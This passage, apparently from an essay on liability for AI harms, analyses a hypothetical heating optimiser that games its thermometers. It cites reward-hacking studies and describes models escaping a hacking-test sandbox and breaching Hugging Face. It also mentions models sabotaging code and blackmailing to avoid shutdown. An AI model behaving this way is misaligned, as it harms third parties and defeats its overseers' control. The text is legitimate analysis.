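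Thoma's examples assume independent cases, but a frost can affect many buildings at once. On the engineers' figures, a hard frost comes in one winter out of five, and a fifth of buildings without a minimum then flood. If all 100,000 buildings share the same weather, a winter with a hard frost brings 20,000 floods, costing £400 million, and other winters bring none. The average is still 4,000 floods a year, but the maker now faces a gamble too, and after a run of mild winters its records would show no floods.

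### Who decides when the objective is silent

Knowing the risk is useful only to someone who can act on it. The economist Oliver Hart and his colleagues based a theory of contracts on the observation that no contract covers every situation, because the parties can't foresee them all or describe them precisely enough for a court. It therefore matters who holds the residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A building's owner normally holds these rights over it. Under Hart's theory, the party whose effort matters most should own the asset, because control makes that party more confident of benefiting from the work they put into it.

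In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that an objective given to an AI system is an incomplete contract too. "Make the bill as small as possible" doesn't cover empty flats in a frost. When a caretaker's instructions don't cover a situation, he relies on custom and on what he thinks a court or an employer would expect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need some comparable way to fill in what their objectives leave out.

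The optimiser fills the gap in its objective by itself at three in the morning, but the maker chose beforehand whether it carries on, stops or asks when it meets a situation unlike those it was tested in. If the software runs on the maker's computers, the maker can also change that behaviour overnight in every building. The manager may be able to cap the hours a flat goes without heat, but perhaps only if the maker has provided a setting for it.

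Hart's theory concerns incentives to invest, not compensation, so it doesn't directly imply that whoever has residual control should pay for floods. But control and payment fit together well, because charging a manager for behaviour that only the maker can change penalises someone who can't correct it. If the maker hands over a program that the manager can alter freely and the maker can no longer access, the manager has more control, and the same argument favours charging her.

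### European product liability

The revised EU rules on product liability rely on a similar idea of control. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defects even when they are not at fault, and it counts software as a product. Its preamble mentions AI systems by name and includes software that customers access over a network. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules continue to cover earlier ones.

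A neighbour who lives in the damaged flat could use these rules, because they cover injury and damage to property. They don't cover property used only for professional purposes, so the owner of a flooded office would have to rely on other law. They also don't cover purely financial loss, so the manager with the bad gas contract would get nothing under them, and neither would customers whose AI agents lose money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear its AI agent's losses.

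Liability without fault still requires a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect". A heating system that lets pipes freeze unless someone changes a setting probably fails this test, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble also states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm, a description that seems to fit the optimiser and its thermometers almost exactly.

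The neighbour has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the optimiser works. The court must then presume the defect or link unless the maker proves otherwise.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software they still control, including software they can update. So a maker that can still update its optimiser can't blame what the optimiser learned after the sale, the way the manufacturer of Matthias's lift could.

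The maker still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, regardless of what the maker knew. If an ordinary simulation would have revealed the trick with the thermometers, the defence fails, even if the maker never ran one. If no available method would have revealed it, the maker may escape liability, but the directive lets member states remove this protection, either by keeping existing national rules or by adding new ones for particular types of product. The defence should also weaken quickly for software under the maker's control, because once one flood has been investigated, everyone else can discover the problem.

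The manager's carelessness doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the neighbour, so the maker can be liable for the full £20,000 even if the manager ignored a warning. National law decides whether the maker can recover some of the money from her. No contract between the maker and the manager can limit the neighbour's claim.

These rules barely cover claims against the manager. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims, including those against users. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, and that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for liability legislation again in October 2026. Centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.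 The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, but it doesn't give a neighbour a general right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal, including how to assign responsibility along a chain of suppliers.

### American proposals and disputes

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish enough information about them. Like the *Lawfare* argument about the doctor, it would shift the loss towards a user who has been told the risk. ARI's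 *AI Liability Report* (August 2025) reviewed several ways of dealing with harm from AI agents, found limits to each and called for research into combining them.

California's ban on blaming the AI doesn't settle how developers and users should divide a loss. Srinivasan (2026) objects that such laws assume a simple chain from developer to user, and wants lawmakers to require records that make an agent's actions traceable. Without such records, it would be hard to tell whether a flood came from the manager's objective or the maker's software.

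A break-in in the summer of 2026 made the question more urgent. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it. OpenAI was both maker and user, so the loss does not have to be divided between the two. The remaining question is whether OpenAI should pay only if it was careless.

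Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that a developer should pay however careful it was, because care cannot remove all of the risk. American courts already apply strict liability to activities such as blasting, but Shavell (2018) explains that they require an activity to be uncommon as well as highly dangerous despite reasonable care. He thinks requiring it to be uncommon is a serious mistake, since this exempts common dangers that may do more harm in total. The same requirement would hinder Porcaro's proposal if courts considered AI as a whole, which more than a billion people use, but less so if they considered only tests of hacking ability. A widely used heating optimiser would meet neither requirement.

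Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry more about how investigators describe the incident. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and argue that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from the decisions of the company's managers. A court would examine those decisions under negligence, but they would matter much less under Porcaro's rule. The law is still unsettled. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that its rival Anthropic calls liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

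### Objectives the maker didn't choose

Makers can fairly object that they don't write their customers' objectives. If the maker pays for every flood, a manager can switch off the default minimum, keep the extra £200 and leave the maker to pay for another £700 of damage on average. The maker could lock the setting, but some customers with no empty flats would then lose money for nothing. The maker of an agent that accepts any goal in words can't check every goal in advance.

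Splitting every loss equally can leave both sides with too little reason to act. Suppose a better sensor costs £400 and prevents £700 of average damage. If manager and maker each pay half the damage, the sensor saves each of them only £350, so neither will buy it alone. They could agree to share its cost, but only if both know about the danger. Shavell proved a related result, that no rule based only on the harm and on how careful each side was can always lead both injurer and victim to behave efficiently, because each would have to bear the whole loss. In his later survey he notes that both could bear it if injurers paid the state and victims bore their own losses, but the neighbour would then get no compensation.

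A better rule makes the division depend on what each party did. The maker could pay for floods in general, while a manager who removed a safeguard or ignored a clear warning would pay for the floods this caused. She would then lose £700 on average by switching off the minimum to gain £200. The maker would still pay for the floods that nobody foresaw, and would have a reason to look for tricks like the one with the thermometers. But a court would have to decide what counts as a clear warning, and makers would have a strong incentive to issue too many warnings.

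### Deterring useful systems

If liability covers the harm a system causes but not the harm that happens without it, it can also discourage people from using systems that would have reduced harm. Suppose the maker pays for the optimiser's floods and adds £100 to the price, but nobody charges managers for floods that happen under a careful caretaker. A manager who would save only £50 by switching to the optimiser, before the price increase, keeps the caretaker, even though switching would also reduce the neighbour's average damage by £100.

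In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) finds that AI fits existing tort law better than many people assume. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he thinks AI raises distinctive problems only with complex systems and with systems that benefit third parties. Systems that benefit third parties matter here because a maker that pays for all the harm its product does, but can't charge for all the good, will supply too little of the product.

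In a 2010 article cited by Hylton (2013), Polinsky and Shavell concluded more generally that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. Hylton also cites a reply defending product liability. Polinsky and Shavell relied partly on the fact that makers of dangerous products lose customers, but this gives the neighbour little protection because he isn't a customer. The manager might keep buying an optimiser that flooded other people's homes as long as it kept her own bill low.

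### Makers who can't pay, and insurance

Liability deters a maker less if it can't pay for all the damage. Suppose the maker has £50 million and all 100,000 buildings share the same weather. In a hard frost, floods would cost £400 million without a minimum temperature and £50 million with one. The maker loses everything in either case, so liability gives it no reason to add the minimum.

Compulsory insurance could restore the maker's incentive to change the default, because an insurer that had to cover all the damage would need to charge at least £800 per building without the minimum and £100 with it. But the insurer would need enough capital or reinsurance to cover a winter with £400 million of damage. It would also have to know about the danger. It could check temperature settings much more easily than the behaviour of a learning system, and its premium for a new optimiser would be partly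 a guess.

Governments can instead require precautions directly. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares regulation with liability on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A rule requiring a minimum temperature would work even if the maker had no money. But it would do nothing about the thermometers unless a regulator had thought of them, whereas liability gives the maker a reason to look for dangers that nobody has identified. The EU directive leaves a smaller role for public action. Member states may set up compensation schemes for cases where a liable company is insolvent.

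Britain combines some of these approaches for self-driving cars. The European think tank interface describes the Automated Vehicles Act as moving liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once a vehicle is autonomous enough. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker. A similar scheme for heating optimisers would let the neighbour repair his ceiling before the insurers settled their dispute about the thermometers.

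## Whether foreseeing the kind of outcome is enough

Whether the careful manager's flood was foreseeable depends on how we describe it, and this is the first point on which the rival views disagree. Nobody predicted that bursts of heat beside the thermometers would freeze a pipe in an outside wall, but many people would predict that a system whose only goal is a low bill will sacrifice something its user forgot to mention. Matthias finds a responsibility gap because he describes harms in detail, and nobody could have expected them at that level of detail. Honoré and Porter hold people responsible for results they foresaw only in outline, or not at all. Those who measure blame by risk need a description specific enough to have a probability.

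Broader descriptions always make an outcome look more foreseeable. If every event of type A is also an event of type B, then

P(A) ≤ P(B).

On the engineers' figures for a building with no minimum temperature, the chance of a flood after the optimiser leaves the empty flats cold is 3.75% a winter. The chance of a flood from any cause is 4%, and the chance of some harm to somebody is higher still, although no one has estimated it. A more detailed description lowers the probability. If a flood is equally likely on each of 90 winter nights, the chance of one on a particular night is about 0.04%. How likely the flood looks therefore depends on how specifically it is described, so the manager's lawyer has a reason to add details and the neighbour's lawyer has a reason to leave them out.

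### How courts describe an accident

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship taking on fuel in Sydney Harbour, carelessly let oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's manager made enquiries, concluded the oil would not burn on water, and let the welding go on. Molten metal apparently lit floating cotton waste, the oil caught fire, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water, though they could have expected it to foul the wharf, which it also did.

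An older English rule made careless people pay for every direct result of their carelessness. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an appeal from Australia, the Privy Council rejected that rule and held that they pay only for harm of a foreseeable kind. It treated damage by fire as a different kind of harm from fouling by oil.

In 1963 the House of Lords decided *Hughes v Lord Advocate*. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone for a tea break, leaving an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole, its paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, fell in and was severely burned. The judges decided in his favour because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury from the lamps, even though the explosion that caused them was unforeseeable.

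American courts often start by asking what made the conduct careless. Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Its commentary gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, so he is not liable for her broken toe.

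Suppose that in the original flood, a reasonable manager would have known that pipes can freeze in an unheated building, but would not have guessed that an optimiser would leave the empty flats unheated. The table gives the likely verdicts under these rules, assuming that leaving out the minimum temperature was careless.

| What the manager had to foresee | *The Wagon Mound* | *Hughes* | Section 29 |
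|---|---|---|---|
| The optimiser leaves empty flats cold in a frost, and a pipe there bursts | Not liable | Liable, since she need not foresee the route | Not liable, since a sequence she couldn't foresee can't be what made her careless |
| A frozen pipe floods a neighbour | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| The optimiser damages something its objective left out | Liable | Liable | Doubtful, since so vague a risk may not make her choice careless |

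Most courts would probably choose the middle description, but the commentary on section 29 concedes that no rule fixes how general the description should be. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a bath of very hot molten liquid. A splash would have been foreseeable. Instead, the cover reacted to the heat a minute or two later, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the injured man lost. That decision is hard to reconcile with treating an exploding lamp as a variation on a lamp burn.

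The broadest description of the risk would make the manager liable for too much. Suppose a burglar sees frost on the inside of the windows, realises that the flat is empty and breaks in. If foreseeing damage to something her objective left out were enough for liability, she would have to pay for the burglary too. If the relevant risk was frozen pipes, the burglary falls outside it, like the injury to the child's toe.

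The cost of a precaution also affects what courts regard as foreseeable. In 1966 the Privy Council decided a separate case brought by the owners of two ships that burned at the Sydney wharf. The shipowners could argue that the fire was foreseeable, which the wharf's owners had good reason to avoid because their own men had been welding beside the oil. The judges held that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. Ignoring even a small risk was careless, they held, because spilling the oil did nobody any good and stopping it would have cost nothing. The courts therefore treated the same fire as unforeseeable in the first case and foreseeable in the second. The second ruling counts against the original manager, who could have had a minimum temperature set for £200.

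The careful manager has a defence that does not depend on how broadly the outcome is described. She foresaw frozen pipes and took the precaution her engineers recommended. She was careless only if she should also have guarded against surprises in general, and whether she should have depends partly on how common such surprises are.

### How often AI systems take shortcuts

Researchers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for cases where a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, usually because the objective leaves something out. The thermometer trick is an example. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built tasks in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding, where a model could score highly by taking unintended actions. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible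 rate in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates and the Claude models the lowest.

The rate of cheating varies widely with the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7%. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see exactly how the research tasks would be scored. A heating optimiser can always see how it will be scored, because its user gives it the scoring formula.

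The percentages that laboratories publish are not always shares of tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the model was 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on agentic tasks especially prone to them. That figure compares two rates without giving either. The system card (Anthropic, 2025) covered tests for reward hacking, including a set of impossible tasks whose published numbers the company later had to correct.

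Published counts of cheating may also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

This evidence does not give a single rate, but anyone who builds these systems now knows this general kind of behaviour well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a heading for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". A maker that assesses its product for a behaviour can hardly claim later that it had never thought of it.

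### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's July 2026 incident is a good test of how much that familiarity matters, because the company has published a detailed account of what it expected and what it had already seen. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each of the 898 tasks requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's scoring program checked only the answer, not whether the model had used the skill the company wanted to measure.

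The models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many already had the right answer by then, so the extra effort did not improve their scores. They had read about a version of the benchmark that also checks how a model found its answer, and wrongly assumed that OpenAI's version did the same.

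In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that its benchmarks ran in a "highly isolated environment". It had deliberately turned off some of the safeguards in its products to measure the most the models could do. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company* reports that OpenAI saw no danger as long as the test stayed isolated, and that some commentators suspected an overly vague prompt.

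In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages between them that drew them away from their goals. OpenAI also states that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models. Both statements can be true, because the first describes the incident in detail and the second describes its general kind.

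A description between the two is more useful here, namely that models under test reach outside computers without permission. OpenAI had foreseen that. Its technical report lists unauthorised network activity among the risks the isolation was meant to prevent.

OpenAI had also seen this kind of behaviour before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May an internal team noticed a model reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and they advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, the security team tightened the controls, and testing resumed on 7 July. The break-in followed within a week. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand the significance of the models' behaviour, and that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

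In this case, foreseeability is a less difficult and less important issue than whether OpenAI took enough care, given what it knew. In its favour, OpenAI had tested the isolation, and the models defeated it by finding weaknesses that nobody knew about. Against it, OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. Those might have interfered with a test of maximum ability, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have.

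### Who accepted responsibility

OpenAI named its own models as the cause on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." In August the company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It has therefore accepted that it caused the harm and given the sort of explanation that a responsible party owes, but it has not accepted legal liability.

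Lawyers disagree about whether a developer should be liable when its autonomous agent hacks a company. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote in August that the law would be clear if a person had done the hacking, but nobody could yet say who is liable when an autonomous agent does it. On 29 September a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST argues "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Its claims rest on California's laws against unfair business practices and unauthorised access to computers. LASST says responding to the incident diverted its work and resources, and it wants a court order making OpenAI change how it develops its models. OpenAI calls the suit without merit,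 Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

The level of description matters again in this lawsuit, because LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the allegation as a failure to rein in hundreds of agents that OpenAI knew were out of control. OpenAI says that some staff knew before July that models under test were getting onto the internet, but that it did not know they were inside Hugging Face until 20 July, when the break-in was over. Whether knowing about the internet access is enough may decide that part of the case. The order LASST wants has a similar weakness, since part of it would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, and the company could obey that while its models accessed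 them without its knowledge.

Under strict liability of the sort Porcaro proposes, a court would not have to decide whether the defendant took enough care, but it would still have to decide how to describe the harm. American courts limit strict liability for dangerous activities to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v Preston Mill* (1954), a logging company's blasting frightened a farmer's mink, and the mothers killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to hold the company strictly liable because people regard blasting as dangerous for other reasons. If hacking tests became subject to strict liability, a break-in would plainly be covered. If a model caused harm by some unrelated route, the parties could dispute whether that harm was of the kind that makes hacking tests dangerous.

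### Whether earlier failures are warning enough

Each published failure seems to make the next one easier to foresee. American courts accept a version of this argument when they let a claimant use earlier accidents to show that a defendant knew of a danger, but they usually require those accidents to be substantially similar to the one in the case.

By July 2026, AI companies had ample warning that models cheat on tests, but much less warning that they would break into another company to do so. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Companies now have more specific warning. AISI reported the same month that it had accidentally set a model a hacking test with no solution, and that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The model did no damage, but the circumstances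 closely resemble those of the OpenAI incident.

Impossible tasks seem to be a large part of the pattern. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up in those discussions:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

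A developer who gives a capable model a hacking task it can't solve, with no acceptable way to give up, now has good reason to expect trouble of this kind.

A building manager learns much less from the same publications. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, and mentions earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Someone who had read all of it would know that AI agents sometimes behave badly, but would have no reason to think about pipes. The thermometer trick is closer to the published cases, because improving a measurement without improving the thing measured is one of the oldest forms of reward hacking. The maker of a heating optimiser should know that literature and could reasonably have tested for the trick, but it is harder to expect that of its customers.

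If foreseeing that an optimiser "may do something harmful" were enough to make someone culpable, everyone who delegates would be culpable, even those who delegate to a person, since a caretaker may do something harmful too. The careful manager would be as culpable as the original one, because both could have foreseen that much. The warning also applies equally to every option, so it gives nobody a reason to choose one over another.

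A better test is whether foreseeing the outcome, under a given description, would have led a reasonable person to act differently. "The optimiser will withdraw heat wherever heat earns nothing" passes, because someone who thought of it would cap the number of hours a flat can go unheated, or at least ask an engineer whether cold flats matter. "It may do something harmful" justifies only general precautions, such as a trial period, alerts that somebody reads, a way to stop the system and insurance. Someone who has taken the general precautions worth taking has dealt with the general risk, even if harm follows. On this test the original manager should have foreseen the flood, while the careful manager probably did enough, unless a trial would have revealed the trick.

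Under this test, if no precaution would work, the only way to act differently is not to delegate at all. Whether a vague fear is a good enough reason for that depends on what is at stake. Giving up the optimiser would cost the manager £2,050 a year on average, to avoid surprises that would probably be no worse than a flood. A laboratory that postponed a hacking test would lose time and information, but the harm it avoided could be far larger and could fall on people who had never heard of the hacking test.

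### Records that would help

Nobody knows how often each kind of harm follows from each kind of task and objective, which makes the general fear harder to weigh. Most of the available numbers come from tests designed to provoke shortcuts, or are counts of cases without the total number of tasks. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by AI agents. If there were 30,000 cases, the rate would be 0.3% if the agents had done 10 million tasks, and 0.0003% if they had done 10 billion.

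Useful records on heating optimisers would group buildings by objective (a low bill alone, or a low bill with a minimum temperature) and count the floods per winter in each group. They would also show how broadly the risk can usefully be described. Suppose optimisers that minimise only the bill flood neighbours in about 4% of winters, whichever company makes them. "An optimiser with a cost-only objective floods a neighbour" would then be a known risk, in Knight's sense, and a manager could fairly be expected to allow for it. If the rate ranged from 0.1% for one product to 20% for another, that description would be too broad to help her judge the risk in her own building.

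Estimating the chance of a rare harm takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the chance of a flood in a building each winter is below 0.5%, a maker would need records of about 600 flood-free winters, counted across independent buildings, since 0.995^600 is just under 5%. Buildings that share a frost are not independent, so the real number would be higher. A new kind of agent may change several times before anyone has collected that much data.

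Records of harm still would not show what a reasonable manager would have foreseen. Researchers could measure that more directly by showing a few hundred building managers the optimiser's objective before any accident and asking them to list what might go wrong. If 60% mentioned frozen pipes and none mentioned the thermometers, a court would have a much firmer basis for treating the two floods differently.

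## How people assign blame, and how delegating changes what they do

The rival views also differ on whether to judge a rule of responsibility by what it leads people to do. Economists such as Shavell judge rules this way. Enoch and Marmor allow incentives to help decide who pays, but not how much blame a manager deserves, even if blaming her more heavily would make other managers careful. Honoré's position is in between, because he required the practice both to be fair and to benefit the people it applied to.

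Economists predict the effects of assigning responsibility by assuming that people respond to the costs they expect to bear. Psychologists and experimental economists have tested how observers blame someone who has delegated, and whether people behave worse when another person or a machine acts for them.

### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to judge medical decisions. In one case, an operation would relieve a heart patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor goes ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the doctor's decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said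 no, though they had given higher ratings after successes.

The students might have suspected that the doctor knew more than the story mentioned. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

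*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Their ratings of the doctor's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Only 44 people said that results should not count, and when asked on a five-point scale whether results should count, people gave an average answer above 4. Most people in the replication apparently did not regard the effect as a mistake, whereas most of Baron and Hershey's students did.

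On this evidence, people would think worse of the manager whose building flooded than of the one whose town had a mild winter, even if they knew that both had taken the same 4% risk. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a useful clue when observers don't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose half of all managers set a minimum temperature, which cuts the risk of a flood from 4% to 0.5%, and a neighbour can't see the settings. After a flood, the chance that the manager set no minimum is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.005), or about 89%. But if the neighbour has read the settings, the flood gives him no further evidence about whether the manager set one.

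Someone who judges rules by their effects may not mind the bias. If people blame managers equally for every flood and never otherwise, a manager who sets no minimum can expect eight times as much blame as one who does, because a flood is eight times as likely. This gives managers a reason to set a minimum, much as strict liability does. The incentive works less well if blame for a flood also depends on who or what was running the heating.

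### When another person makes the choice

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied delegation between people. Students in Zurich played in groups of four for real money. Player A could split 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or unequally, giving himself and player B 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could also let B choose. One of the other two, picked at random, could then give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group.

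When A chose the unequal split himself, he lost 4.27 points on average. When he left the choice to B and B chose the unequal split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Delegating was A's most profitable option, and many players recognised this. When punishment was possible, 56% delegated, compared with 17% when the others had no way to punish anyone.

In another version, A could leave the choice to a die, with a 40% chance of the unequal split. If the die produced that split, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 if he chose it himself. Using the die reduced his loss a little, but much less than delegating to a person did.

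Bartling and Fischbacher explain these patterns with a simple measure that divides responsibility for the unfair result among the players in proportion to how much each player's choice raised its probability. The measure assigns no responsibility to chance, and none to anyone if the unfair result doesn't happen. It explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based only on the result and 29% for one based on intentions. Its use of probability resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness, but Enoch and Marmor would reject its condition that the bad result must happen.

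If observers treat an optimiser like the die, it protects a manager from blame less than a caretaker does. Applying the experiment's figures roughly to the building, she could expect 1% × 1.31, or 0.0131 points of punishment each winter with the caretaker. With an optimiser that has a minimum temperature, she could expect 0.5% × 2.98, or 0.0149 points. Her expected punishment would be slightly higher with the safer system because there would be no caretaker to take the blame. The real figures would surely differ, since the unfair split made A richer, whereas the manager gains nothing from a flood.

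### When the agent is a machine

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares on German domestic routes rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can avoid punishment for bad outcomes by delegating to a machine.

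At a German university, 149 people each solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For 76 of them the agent was another person, and for 73 it was a program designed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The experimenters picked one answer at random, and the other participant got the bonus if it was correct. That participant could also raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4 (40 units), and named an amount in advance for each possible case. The table shows the average amounts.

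| Type of agent available | Own work failed | Agent failed | Own work succeeded | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7.29 | 8.26 | 20.28 | 20.94 |
| Machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 23.78 | 27.00 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received 4.43 units more than people who had done the work themselves (p = 0.041). Delegating to a person made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

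The evidence for this is fairly weak. All the averages are rewards, so people who delegated to a machine that failed received a bigger bonus rather than a smaller fine. Those who delegated to a machine also received 3.22 units more after a success. That difference was not significant, but it is nearly as large as the one after a failure, so participants may simply have approved of using the machine. The paper also doesn't directly test whether the 4.43-unit gap for machines differs from the 0.97-unit gap for people.

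A human agent took most of the blame in Zurich but none in Germany, perhaps because player B chose to enrich himself at other people's expense, whereas the agent in Germany only got a puzzle wrong. The flood the optimiser caused is more like the wrong puzzle answer, because nobody wanted it.

The wish to avoid blame didn't seem to drive the choice to delegate in Germany. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to the person, but the difference was not significant. People delegated more when they thought they had made many mistakes themselves. This was a weaker test than the one in Zurich, because Feier and colleagues had no version without rewards and punishments for comparison.

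Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI agent that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the user's blame and the AI's on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, the user's blame averaged 87 and the AI's 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. The figures were almost the same when the AI also chose the goal, so setting an innocent objective seems to have added very little to the user's blame. This fits badly with Honoré's idea that people who place a bet should answer for how it turns out.

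These ratings also depended on how the story described the software. When Carro and Lagnado split the same AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. Mentioning a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's blame. Participants could have given everyone 100, but they seem to have treated blame as something to share out, a view that Baum and colleagues reject.

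Jurors have to divide fault among the parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports a study in which 199 mock jurors did this for harm involving AI systems, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. If the company that deployed the AI were liable for it as an employer is for an employee, the company would take on the AI's whole share. But in 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of that share went to the user or the victim. Part of this came from scaling everyone's share up to a total of 100%, which raises the victim's share too. After the researchers allowed for that, the figure was 27%.

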